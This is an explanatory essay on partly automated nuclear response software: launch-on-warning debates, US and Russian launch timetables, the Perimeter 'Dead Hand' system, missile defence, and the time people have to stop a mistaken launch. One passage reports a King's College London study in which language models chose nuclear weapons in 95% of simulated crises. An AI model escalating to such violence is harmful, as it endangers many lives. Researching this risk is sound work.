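# Partly automated response software in nuclear early-warning systems and the risk of actions that people cannot stop

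## The concern and where it came from

A nuclear early-warning system is the network of satellites, radars, computers and crews that a state uses to detect and assess a possible missile attack. Satellites and radars look for missiles in flight, and underwater listening devices track the submarines and ships that could launch them. Computers use these signals to identify the objects and calculate their speed, altitude and where they are heading. The crews then judge whether an attack is under way. Most of what the public knows about how these systems work internally concerns the United States, and much of it was published in the 1980s. The systems have since grown more complex, and the details are largely secret.

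States built early-warning systems to protect their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Deterrence depends on this capability because an attacker who expects devastating retaliation has no reason to begin. A state that trusts its second-strike capability can let the warheads land and find out what happened before it retaliates. If it fears losing its missiles on the ground, however, it has a motive to launch them after detecting an attack and before the warheads land, which is called launch on warning.

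The policy has had critics inside the US government. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, published a memorandum in which the army officer William Odom argued against launching the land-based Minuteman missiles quickly on an electronic warning. Odom wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the missiles would in any case hit silos the Soviet Union had already emptied. He advised removing the option from the US nuclear war plan, but the government disregarded the advice.

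Launch on warning is a rule about when to launch, and it leaves open who or what decides. It covers both a president who reads a warning and orders a launch ten minutes later and a computer that fires by itself. To distinguish such cases, it helps to separate software that reports an attack from response software, which starts, prepares or passes on a reaction to one. A computer that concludes that five missiles are on their way and shows that number on a screen is reporting, but it is also responding if it sends missile crews a preparatory order that no officer has given. A mistake in the reporting software gives somebody a false belief, while one in the response software starts an action that somebody then has to notice and stop.

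Response software is semi-automatic when it carries out some steps without a human order and leaves at least one step to a person. An office fire alarm, for example, closes the fire doors and brings the lifts down on its own, but leaves the fire brigade to put out the fire. A system has a human in the loop if it acts only after a person approves, like a bank's computer that holds a large payment until a clerk releases it. It has a human on the loop if it acts unless a person stops it, like an office computer that will restart in sixty seconds unless its user clicks "cancel". If nobody responds, the payment stays on hold, but the computer restarts.

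### Computer scientists and the courts in the 1980s

Computer professionals in West Germany and the United States took up the issue at about the same time. The German association FIfF, a forum of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility, dates from 1984. Kreowski and Lye (2021) recall in *Künstliche Intelligenz zieht in den Krieg*, published in the association's own journal, that a main reason for founding it was the prospect of automatic early-warning systems in Europe. Many specialists feared an accidental nuclear war because warning times were short and large software had glaring faults.

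Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued the U.S. defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to have launch on warning declared unconstitutional in peacetime. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility backed the suit. Johnson argued that only Congress may declare war, and that a launch on a false alarm would begin one before Congress could meet. He also argued that the president may not hand the commander in chief's decision to a computer, because doing so gives up the discretion that the Constitution grants the president.

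A federal district court dismissed the suit in July 1984 as a political question, which courts leave to the other branches of government. Three appeal judges heard the case in San Francisco on July 10, 1985. One of them put Johnson's theory to the government's lawyer more sharply than the plaintiff's side had. In the judge's version, whoever sets up a system in which no human takes part in the decision to strike has already made that decision, and the president had made it without Congress. The government's lawyer replied that the Constitution leaves military affairs to the president and Congress, and that Congress was paying for any such capability.

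The judges also pressed Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, on whether the capability existed. She sometimes described a system that the government was openly threatening to use and sometimes one already in place, and she said that Johnson did not intend to prove what orders the armed forces were working under. *The State* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reported that the appeal court upheld the dismissal in November 1985, but on different grounds from the lower court's. It ruled that there was no evidence that the United States had officially adopted such a policy, and that federal courts cannot issue advisory opinions. The litigation therefore did not establish whether an automatic launch system existed.

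The complaint's second weakness was its broad definition of launch-on-warning capability, which covered any set of procedures that allows a retaliatory launch after an electronic warning and before anyone has confirmed that fighting has begun. This includes both a computer that launches on its own and a president who reads the warning and gives the order, but only the computer plainly takes away the president's discretion. Johnson's delegation argument therefore also needed a reason to think that a president who has only a few minutes to decide, based on a screen, has no real discretion.

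Some opponents thought the technical argument was too narrow. *"Launch On Warning"*, an article in the American magazine Science for the People, noted that many critics relied on the impossibility of making the technology perfect, and argued that political forces were also at work. A state that adopts launch on warning can present itself as non-aggressive and interested only in deterrence. The policy would keep that appeal whether or not the software improved.

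### Why a person in charge might not be enough

Two German computer scientists, Karl Hans Bläsius and Jörg Siekmann, supplied the reasoning that Johnson's case lacked. Bläsius was professor of computer science at the Trier University of Applied Sciences from 1990 to 2017 and still teaches there. Siekmann took up Germany's first professorship in artificial intelligence in 1983. They published a long article on computer-based warning and decision systems in the journal *Informatik-Spektrum* in 1987 and have returned to the subject several times, including in *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* ("AI in military early-warning systems"; Bläsius and Siekmann, 2021). Their argument has five premises.

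1. The data are uncertain, vague and incomplete. Uncertain information supports a conclusion only most of the time: the owner of a car is usually the person driving it, but may have lent it to a daughter. Vague information comes in degrees, and no sharp line separates a bright signal from a dim one. Information is incomplete when a steerable missile slips past some of the sensors, so that a crew cannot count on a second, independent source to check the first. A program can reason from such material, but its conclusions inherit the doubt. As long as nothing in the data contradicts a wrong conclusion, the program has no way of discovering the mistake.

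2. Large software contains errors. By 1983 the North American air defence command, NORAD, was running about ten million lines of code. Engineers can test such a system only against simulated attacks, never against the event for which they built it.

3. The time for a decision is a few minutes, and new weapons such as hypersonic missiles will shorten it.

4. People cannot check the machine in that time. An automatic classification often rests on hundreds of features, and the system can seldom give reasons that a person could follow. Even if it printed out the features, nobody could verify them before the deadline. The crew can mostly only believe the result.

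5. Nobody can correct a wrong counterstrike once it has begun.

The two men conclude from this that launch on warning is intolerable whether a person, a machine or some mixture decides, because the survival of humanity should never depend on one such decision. They write that in the United States the final decision still rests with the president, partly because everybody involved knows the systems make mistakes. Their argument against launch on warning applies whether or not the software counts as artificial intelligence.

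They also don't claim that people judge better than machines. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew that was expecting an American attack mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down. A machine using only the radar echo and the flight plans might not have fired. They contrast this with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer report of five incoming missiles to be false.

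The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third holds only for a state that has chosen to respond before the missiles land. As Bläsius and Siekmann acknowledge, a state with a secure second strike can wait for the impact and still have time to answer, so the deadline comes from the policy as much as from the missiles. *The Risk of Accidental Nuclear War and the War in Ukraine* (2022) questions whether a nuclear power that believes its existence is in danger would wait. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that software that analyses sensor data faster could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. This helps only if they can trust the analysis, and Chatham House warns of false positives.

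The fourth premise looks too strong. Petrov rejected the satellite's warning without auditing its output, because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. People can reject other conclusions on similar grounds, without checking the features behind them. But this kind of judgement depends on the political background, which can mislead as well as help. Bläsius and Siekmann describe how it might fail in a crisis. An unrelated event happens at the same time as a false alarm, and the people assessing the alarm look for a causal link, find a plausible one, and take the alarm to be genuine. The human check is therefore weakest in a crisis, when a mistake would do the most harm.

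Bläsius returned to the subject in a book published in February 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Krieg* ("Artificial Intelligence and War"). According to Marischka's largely favourable review, *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null* (2026), the book explains a trade-off that bears on the first premise. Any program that sorts signals into classes needs a threshold. In missile warning, a low threshold catches more of the real attacks (high recall), but a smaller share of the alarms are genuine (low precision). A high threshold has the opposite effect. With imperfect data, no threshold eliminates both missed attacks and false alarms, and designers who fear missing an attack will tend to accept more false alarms.

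The book also contains a bolder claim, which Marischka quotes at the head of the review: if the probability of an event is permanently greater than zero, the event is certain to happen, and only the date is open. This is nearly right. Let $p_i$ be the chance of an accidental nuclear war in year $i$, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through $n$ years is then

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

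If the yearly chance of war stays at 1% (a figure for illustration only), the chance of getting through a century without one is about 37%, and it shrinks towards zero as the centuries pass. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every year, it never reaches zero, yet the chance of a war ever happening is just under 2%. Bläsius's conclusion follows if the risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, but not merely because the risk is always positive. Efforts to reduce the risk are meant to move it from the first case towards the second.

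Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, complains that researchers and policymakers have fixated on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats. One example is a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, and the headlines that followed. The complaint is strong against stories about a machine that decides to attack, but much weaker against the five premises, in which a person may still give the order, but for a bad reason.

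### Where the aircraft come in

The comparison with crashed airliners has only a slight basis in this literature. It appears in Neue Entspannungspolitik's *Dokumentation des SWR*, a summary of a programme that the German broadcaster SWR showed on March 25, 2021. There Bläsius warns that artificial intelligence is by no means infallible, and the examples that follow are accidents with self-driving cars and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. It is unclear from the wording whether Bläsius or the programme's makers chose these examples. They illustrate the general point that computers make wrong decisions, and nobody in the summary compares nuclear response software specifically to flight software. The 2021 article by Bläsius and Siekmann does not mention the Boeing crashes. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, a short statement of much the same argument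 from the Bavarian research institute bidt, uses a different analogy, that of a doctor who misreads a patient's symptoms under time pressure.

The doctor example fits the five premises better than the 737 MAX accidents do, because in both, a person with poor data and little time forms a false belief and acts on it. In the accidents, the pilots' problem was that flight software called MCAS was already pushing the nose down, and they could not effectively counter it.

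The five premises lead to an action that nobody can stop only if a sixth is added. Some step of the response must begin without a human order and reach its point of no return, after which nobody can cancel it, before anyone has understood what is happening. Bläsius and Siekmann do not try to show that any existing system meets this condition. Whether a system could meet it depends on the steps between a sensor and a launch, and on which of them a person still has to take.

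## From sensor signal to launch: the steps and the minutes available

Blair, a former missile launch officer, gives a minute-by-minute timetable of the American launch sequence in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). He assumes that Russia fires land-based missiles at the United States and that the president chooses to launch before they land. H is the moment the Russian missiles take off.

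| Minutes | What goes in | Who or what acts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| H+1 | Heat from the rocket plume | Satellites and computers | Detection data, sent to several command posts at once |
| By H+4 | Satellite data | Duty teams at NORAD and Strategic Command | A confidence rating: none, medium or high |
| H+4 to H+9 | A medium or high rating | Duty officers | A conference call with the president and any advisers they can reach |
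| H+9 to H+10 | The rating and the war plans | The head of Strategic Command | A briefing on the threat and the options |
| H+10 to H+15 | Radar echoes | Radars and computers, with duty teams confirming | Confirmation and predicted impact areas |
| H+10 to H+17 | Briefing and updates | The president | A decision |
| H+17 to H+17.5 | The decision and an identity code | The president and the Pentagon war room | Proof that the president gave the order |
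| H+18 to H+20 | The decision | War room officers | A coded launch order to the crews |
| H+20 to H+22 | The launch order | Missile crews | Checked codes, unlocked missiles, launch signals |
| H+22 to H+27 | Launch signals | Equipment in the silos | Missiles in flight |
| H+27 to H+30 | | | The first Russian warheads explode |

Every step in this chain needs a person except the first, when satellites detect the plume, and the last, when the missiles fire.

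The satellites can detect a missile only while its engines burn, which takes four to seven minutes. After that it coasts like a thrown ball, so radars can measure its path and computers can work out where it will land. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists radar sites in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) puts radar detection within 15 minutes of launch, about halfway through a 30-minute flight. That timing has hardly changed in decades, because a radar on the ground still has to wait for the missile to rise above its horizon.

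*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study required by Congress, describes the checks on a warning. Analysts weigh it against the international situation, and conference participants compare the available sources. Two sensors that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, must also both register the attack. Even then, as War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* notes, the sensors cannot detect whether the incoming warheads are armed.

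In Blair's timetable, the president hears the first briefing at about H+9, but the radars report at H+10 at the earliest. A false satellite signal could therefore reach the president before radar could check it. The error should still be caught before the decision at H+17, because by H+15 the radars would have either detected missiles or found none.

Most alarms never reach the president. Borning describes a fairly routine Missile Display Conference, a more serious Threat Assessment Conference, and a Missile Attack Conference that brings in the president. Campbell (1985), in *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts*, cites a congressional report that counted 147 display conferences and five threat assessments between January 1979 and June 1980. Nobody had ever convened a Missile Attack Conference. This record is hard to reconcile with the Carnegie Endowment's (2015) statement that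 under launch on warning the slightest error or malfunction can set off a global catastrophe, since an error has to get past several groups of people first.

### The president's minutes

The president alone can order a launch. Advisers may counsel against it, but the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that they must then transmit the order and carry it out. Blair adds that senior officials sometimes fail to join the call in time, and that those who join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

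Blair estimates that the president would have up to seven minutes to think. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research organisation, estimates two to three minutes at best. Both figures depend on estimates of how long the other steps take, and neither is official. A 1975 RAND report, described by the National Security Archive, provides an independent check on the later steps. It estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. In Blair's timetable, the first missile leaves its silo five minutes after the decision, which would leave two minutes for the climb.

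According to Blair, the launch order is about half the length of a tweet. It contains the launch time, the chosen war plan, codes that unlock the missiles, and codes that prove the order is genuine. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one, so errors can occur in sending orders as well as in the sensors.

Chambers and colleagues object to such timetables and cite an earlier one by Blair as an example. In their account, officials go back and forth between assessing the attack and working out options, nobody presumes that a launch will follow, and a president can take as long as he or she likes. American submarines at sea would survive an attack on the silos. The pressure to launch at once would be high only if a massive strike seemed likely to destroy the land-based missiles, which they consider extremely unlikely.

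This correction is fair, and it makes Blair's timetable a worst case. But the United States keeps the option of launching in that case, and a false alarm that showed hundreds of missiles would put the president on the same timetable.

### The Russian sequence

The Russian chain is much harder to describe. Almost no information about the command system is public, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*. The chapter relies mainly on Blair's 1995 book, so public knowledge of both countries' procedures depends heavily on one researcher.

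According to the chapter, the warning system's command centre sends a "missile attack" signal to the air defence command and the General Staff. Duty officers there judge whether it is credible. Krokus terminals show senior commanders the scale of the attack and the likely impact area. In a surprise attack, the signal also activates Kazbek, the communications system that links the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Russian Life (2025) reports that the president's officers keep a Kazbek terminal, the "nuclear briefcase", near the president at all times.

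The president can then issue a preliminary command, which connects the links a launch order would need, and then the launch order itself. Ryabikhin (2019) writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the missile forces need a code from at least two of the three leaders' briefcases.

The command system blocks a launch order unless there is a "missile attack" signal. This is probably meant to prevent a mistaken launch, but it doesn't help when the sensors are wrong, because a false signal also removes the block. According to the chapter, duty officers would normally have to confirm a satellite warning, but a warning of enough missiles might pass automatically to the top of the chain of command.

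Ryabikhin, who served in the Soviet air force, says that at the warning stage the system raises the threat level by itself. An operator reports the warning over a separate channel and can argue for blocking it as an error. He says the designers had planned to let operators evaluate the satellite picture by eye as well, but later dropped the idea, arguing that highly qualified people write and test the algorithm, whereas an operator has less training and is subject to emotion. The War Zone's *Take A Rare Look Inside Russia's Doomsday Ballistic Missile Warning System* examines footage in which operators still classify the object and confirm the launch, while a map of the object's projected path appears, apparently without their help.

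Public estimates of how long these steps take are vague. The trade publication Army Recognition reports that "several minutes" pass between the satellite alert and the alert to the leadership, and that the radars track missiles at 4,000 to 6,000 kilometres. Ryabikhin writes that satellites detect a launch only about a minute before radar does. That looks too short for a missile from the American Midwest, which has to climb for several minutes before a distant radar can detect it, but it might be right for one fired from a nearby submarine.

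A Russian president can also authorise retaliation in advance and wait, rather than launch at once. Command centres could then launch using their own codes, with the Perimeter system as a reserve channel, but only after losing contact with the president and after detectors had registered nuclear explosions on Russian territory.

### Submarine missiles and hypersonic weapons

A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast leaves much less time. Campbell gives about 15 minutes from launch to impact, with two minutes to choose a response and issue the order. His flight times aren't reliable in general, since he allows two hours for an intercontinental missile and the other sources give about thirty minutes. But Borning gives a similar figure for the Pershing II, an American missile based in Western Europe in the 1980s, which could reach Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less.

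Without the president's seven minutes of thinking time, Blair's steps still take 15 minutes from the Russian launch to the first American one. If a submarine missile took 15 minutes to arrive, a president who decided instantly would launch just as the warhead hit. Radar would detect a nearby missile sooner, and officers might set up the call in less than five minutes, but the president would still have to decide almost immediately or wait for the impact.

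Russian leaders have less time. The American physicist Postol (2022) estimates that they would get 7 to 8 minutes of radar warning of a submarine missile, a third to a quarter of the time American leaders have. He believes Russia's satellites do not watch for launches around the globe. If Russia took five minutes to carry out a launch order, as the United States does in Blair's timetable, its leaders would have two or three minutes in total to assess the warning and decide. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, concludes that such short times force the procedures to be almost automatic, with little or no time to recognise an error.

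Ordinary intercontinental missiles are already hypersonic, meaning they fly faster than five times the speed of sound. One that covers 10,000 kilometres in thirty minutes averages about 5.6 kilometres a second, or sixteen times the speed of sound. The speed of hypersonic weapons, which are often blamed for shrinking these times, is therefore not new. Short flights are not new either, as Borning notes that from the 1960s Polaris missiles on submarines in the Arctic could strike the Soviet Union.

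Hypersonic gliders have changed the flight path. Russia's Avangard, for example, goes up on a rocket, which infrared satellites can still detect, but then flies low and can turn. Radar detects a low object later, and a computer cannot reliably predict the target of an object that may change course. Cortino and Murphy expect such weapons to reduce decision time greatly, but they give no figure. In an attack from Russian territory, the gliders would mainly affect radar confirmation and impact prediction, the steps at H+10 to H+15. The president would still have most of the half hour, but would spend more of it relying on satellites alone.

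Cruise missiles fly low all the way to their targets. Blair expects stealthy ones launched from submarines near the American coast to escape detection until they hit, so there would be no warning to act on.

### Where the point of no return lies

The point of no return differs by weapon. In Blair's timetable, silo missiles launch first, at H+22, and they set the deadline because they cannot move out of the way. Submarines start firing at H+35 to H+40. Bombers based in the United States release their weapons 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch, and commanders can recall the aircraft until then.

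As far as is publicly known, nobody can recall or destroy a missile once it has left its silo. Campbell wrote in 1985 that there was no way to call missiles back. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, an article on a company website, reports that this is still true and quotes Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* to explain why. Test missiles usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile strays. The Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American missiles, refused to fit these explosives to operational missiles in case the Soviet Union found a way to blow up the whole force in flight. Researchers have since proposed ways around this objection.

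These are secondary accounts, but they agree, and the motive is plausible for any nuclear power. The evidence on Russia is thinner. Ryabikhin writes that Russia's newest command system can give modern missiles their targets in flight. If he is right, those missiles can receive instructions after launch. But he does not mention an abort command, and a missile that accepts a new target may not accept an order to abort.

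In Blair's timetable, the first American warheads land no earlier than H+50, 28 minutes after the first silo launch. Everyone involved could learn during that time that the alarm was false and still have no way to stop the missiles.

A stop order is possible in principle before the missiles leave. The official definition quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) covers the "termination" of nuclear operations as well as their start. But Jeffrey Lewis writes in a briefing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that a president could not countermand a launch order after a false alarm. Both can be true if a stop order could be given but would arrive too late.

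### The condition for stopping an error

People can stop an error only if they finish before the point of no return:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < T$$

Here $T$ is the time from when the error enters the chain to the point of no return. In Blair's timetable, a false satellite signal enters at H+1 and the first missile leaves at H+22, so $T$ is 21 minutes. If a stop order travels the same route as a launch order, acting takes about four minutes, two for transmission and two for the crews to check the codes.

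Borning describes two false alerts that show how long noticing, diagnosing and deciding can take. Officers cancelled one in June 1980 after 3 minutes and 12 seconds, and another in November 1979 lasted six minutes. With the four minutes for the stop order, the total is roughly seven to ten minutes, well within the 21 minutes.

With a person in the loop, a mistaken launch is even easier to prevent before H+17, because there is no launch order to cancel. If the president does nothing, no missile is launched, even if nobody works out what has gone wrong.

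This protection ends once the president approves a launch by mistake. The launch order goes out at H+18, and a stop order sent a minute later reaches the silos a minute after it. The stop order could arrive in time only if the launch order set a launch time some minutes ahead, or if the crews were slow.

Now suppose that the person is on the loop, an arrangement that *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls supervised autonomy. In this hypothetical version, which declared American policy rules out, software sends the launch order by itself at H+4 unless somebody intervenes, and the crews carry it out as before. The first missile then leaves at H+8, and $T$ falls from 21 minutes to 7. Officers as quick as those of June 1980 would need 7 minutes and 12 seconds and would miss the deadline by 12 seconds. At the pace of November 1979, they would need 10 minutes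 and miss it by 3 minutes.

The inputs are all too imprecise for the twelve seconds to be meaningful. The loss of 14 minutes is much more robust because it comes from removing the wait for the president.

Faster analysis of the warning data might help, as Chatham House suggests, but faster communications would not, since they would speed up the launch order as much as the stop order. How automation affects people's ability to stop a launch therefore depends on whether the software helps them diagnose a warning or sends the order for them.

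## Which parts of the response have been automated, and why

Computers carry out many steps of a nuclear response, but there is no public proof that any state lets them make the final decision to launch. The closest known case is Perimeter, a system that the Soviet Union built and Russia has kept. Former Soviet officials contradict each other on whether its last step needed a person.

| Function | What the machine does | What remains for people | Public evidence |
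|---|---|---|---|
| Russian attack warning | Sets the threat level and alerts leaders | Disputing the warning, choosing a response | Documented |
| Sending launch orders | Carries an order to the launchers in seconds | Giving the order | Documented |
| Changing targets | Loads new target data into missiles | Choosing the targets | Documented before launch; one account of it in flight |
| Perimeter's command rockets | Broadcast a launch order to other missiles | Switching the system on | Documented |
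| Perimeter's automatic trigger | Orders the rockets to fly when sensors detect an attack | Possibly nothing after activation | Disputed |
| Short-range missile defence | Fires interceptors | Supervising and stopping it | Documented |
| Defence against missiles whose engines are still burning | Detects, aims and perhaps fires within minutes | Approving the shot, if time allows | Proposed |
| An American "dead hand" | Retaliates by preset rules | Writing the rules beforehand | Proposed |

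### Perimeter step by step

Soviet engineers designed Perimeter, known informally as the Dead Hand, to get a launch order to the missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders or cut them off. Several partial accounts together give this sequence:

1. People switch the system on in a crisis. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that the leaders' preliminary command also authorises a reserve command post to issue a launch order itself under certain conditions. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, adds that the General Staff's activation message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles.

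2. Sensors monitor the country for nuclear explosions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, list radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors.

3. If the sensors register an explosion, the system checks whether its link to the General Staff still works.

4. If the link works, the system waits. After 15 minutes to an hour without further signs of attack it shuts down, since people who can order a counterattack are presumably still alive. The figures come from HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' website, so they are only a rough guide.

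5. If the link is dead, there is no wait. Launch authority passes immediately to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.

6. A radio station sends the launch order to command rockets, which carry transmitters. According to Blair, these rockets stand up to 600 miles away, record the order and fire themselves. During a flight of about 30 minutes they signal the nuclear missiles below, which launch without any action by their local crews.

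The Soviet Union tested part of this sequence on November 13, 1984. American intelligence tracked what looked like two ordinary missile tests, 40 minutes apart. Blair learned from Russians who had designed and operated the system that the first missile was a command rocket. The General Staff had activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to the rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American officials confirmed key details. The test showed that the relay worked, but it is not evidence that sensors could have started the sequence, because in Blair's account the General Staff started it.

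A false radar warning could not set off Perimeter by itself. Somebody must have switched the system on, the sensors must register explosions, and the link to the General Staff must be dead. The first and last conditions are not fully independent, because leaders would switch the system on in a crisis, when a conventional strike or a cyberattack might also cut their communications. The sensors would then be the main protection. When an American interviewer asked the Soviet general Varfolomei Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the system, he replied that it was not on and would be activated only in a crisis. He did not say whether the sensors could distinguish an earthquake from a bomb.

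RAND, an American research organisation, treats the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear war. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch could not be known but was clearly higher in a crisis.

A launch may also be hard to stop. The system transfers authority to the bunker because it has lost contact with the leaders. If the leaders are alive and the link has simply broken, they may have no way to tell the officers in the bunker. Those officers are then the only people certain to be able to stop the launch, if the system leaves them a decision to make.

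### The conflict over the last step

The main testimony is Korobushin's, in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews made for the Pentagon. Korobushin had been deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces and was responsible for their control systems. He said in December 1992 that a system was in place to launch all the remaining missiles automatically, even if every command centre and every leader had been destroyed. Light, radioactivity and excess air pressure would together trigger the command rockets, he said, without anyone needing to push a button.

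Viktor Surikov, who had worked on missiles and related systems for more than thirty years, told Hines and colleagues nine months later that he and his subordinates had designed this trigger. His institute's director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then turned it down on the advice of Korobushin, a trusted general, and the trigger "was never realized".

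Korobushin therefore described the device as operational, although according to its designer he had helped to cancel it. Both records are summaries from an interviewer's notes, so they may contain misunderstandings. Another interview in the collection, with the Central Committee adviser Vitalii Kataev, suggests a way to reconcile much of the testimony. According to the summary in Rijmenants (2010), Kataev described the Dead Hand as one of two trigger systems for the command rockets. The rockets could therefore have been on duty, with people able to launch them, whether or not anyone had installed the automatic trigger.

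Podvig cites Soviet documents from the 1980s, which are stronger evidence than recollections. They discuss a mode that leaders would activate in a period of threat, telling the adversary that they had done so. According to Podvig, the documents show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated this way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before a launch. Podvig also says outsiders do not know how much freedom the officers in the reserve post had.

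The operators' freedom to decide matters more than their presence. Blair describes a small team carrying out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else runs automatically. An officer who must turn a key when a light comes on is formally in the loop, but might have been trained never to refuse. An officer with authority to decide could wait or try another radio channel. West Hawaii Today (2012) calls Perimeter "partially automatic" in an article on Valery Yarynich, the Soviet colonel who perfected it. This evidence suggests it was most likely semi-automatic, with people taking the last step, but how much choice they had is unknown.

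It also seems to still be in service. Ryabikhin reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in 2011 that it was on combat duty. Ryabikhin also mentions unconfirmed information that its central component runs on artificial intelligence. This claim is hard to assess because "artificial intelligence" can mean either fixed if-then rules or a modern neural network. Horowitz and colleagues point out that states have used rule-based AI in nuclear operations for decades.

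### Faster orders and new targets

Automation is less controversial where it carries out a decision that somebody has already made. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that an order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site in the Soviet Union. He also gave figures for the rest of the sequence. Radar confirmed an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide, the missiles could leave with about two minutes and 47 seconds to spare:

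$$14{:}00 - 10{:}00 - 0{:}13 - 1{:}00 = 2{:}47.$$

Korobushin took this as proof that the Soviet Union had prepared to launch while an attack was under way. In Podvig's account, however, leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch, although the equipment also allowed a launch on warning alone. The two accounts are compatible, because leaders who could send the order quickly could still choose to wait.

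Newer equipment may remove people from the transmission of orders. Ryabikhin writes that Russia's fifth-generation command system, due for introduction after 2016, can send combat orders directly to missile launchers. In the American sequence, launch crews spend about two minutes checking the codes. A direct link saves that time but removes people who might notice that an order makes no sense.

Retargeting has followed a similar course. In the 1990s the US Air Force installed Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) consoles, which let Minuteman crews load new targets electronically. The in-flight targeting that Ryabikhin describes goes further but works only for the newer Topol-M, Yars and Bulava missiles. Retargeting software does not start a war, but an error in it could send a missile to the wrong city or lead the enemy to mistake a limited strike for a general one.

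### Missile defence

Shooting at incoming missiles is also a response to a warning, and it leaves people even less time to decide than retaliation does. Some short-range defences can fire automatically, including the American Patriot, which shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983, would have extended this to a full Soviet attack. Part of the plan was to hit missiles in the boost phase, while their engines were still burning and before they released their warheads. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for about three to five minutes, and satellites need about one minute to detect them. If, for illustration, an interceptor took two minutes to arrive, people would have at most two minutes to identify the missiles and approve the shot, and no time against the fastest-burning ones.

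Computer scientists such as David Parnas doubted that anyone could make the necessary software trustworthy. Congress also worried about the decision to fire, and in 1987 it barred federal agencies from developing command systems that would let a defence fire on missiles in their boost phase without an "affirmative human decision".

President Donald Trump revived the idea in January 2025 with an order for what became the Golden Dome programme. The order calls for interceptors in space that can hit missiles in the boost phase, so the engines' burning time still limits how long the system has to respond, as it did in the 1980s, although faster computers can shorten the analysis.

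A mistaken interception would do far less damage than a mistaken nuclear launch, but it could still destroy a harmless space rocket or convince another state that an attack on its forces had begun. A working missile shield could also encourage automation on the other side. A state that expects only a few of its missiles to survive a first strike would worry that the shield might stop those few, and so have more reason to launch early.

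### Why states automate

Fear of losing the leadership is the best-documented reason for Perimeter. David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation" in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Kataev told Hines and colleagues that these missiles could not reach most of the Soviet missile force, so they could only have been meant for the leaders in Moscow. His department regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and organised night shifts so that somebody was always on duty.

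The United States dealt with the same problem by delegating authority to people. According to Blair, American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, which are almost the same conditions as Perimeter's. These arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Unlike a machine, a commander can act without permission but can also question a strange situation. A machine will follow its rule even if the rule is mistaken.

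Yarynich and his colleague Zheleznyakov, who both worked on the Soviet side, said that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who trusts the system to retaliate has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes this explanation from the American magazine Wired.

The logic can be put in numbers. Let $q$ be the chance that a warning is genuine, and $s$ the chance that retaliation would still work after the warheads had landed. Launching at once starts a war by mistake with probability $1-q$. Waiting leaves a real attack unanswered with probability

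$$q(1-s).$$

Suppose that $q$ is 50%. If $s$ is only 20%, waiting carries a 40% risk of failing to retaliate, which a frightened leader might weigh against the 50% risk of starting a war by launching immediately. If Perimeter raises $s$ to 90%, the risk of waiting drops to 5%. These figures are invented, but they show why a system that looks like a doomsday machine could make a launch on a false alarm less likely. That benefit must be weighed against the chance that Perimeter itself goes wrong while it is on, and nobody has published an estimate of that chance.

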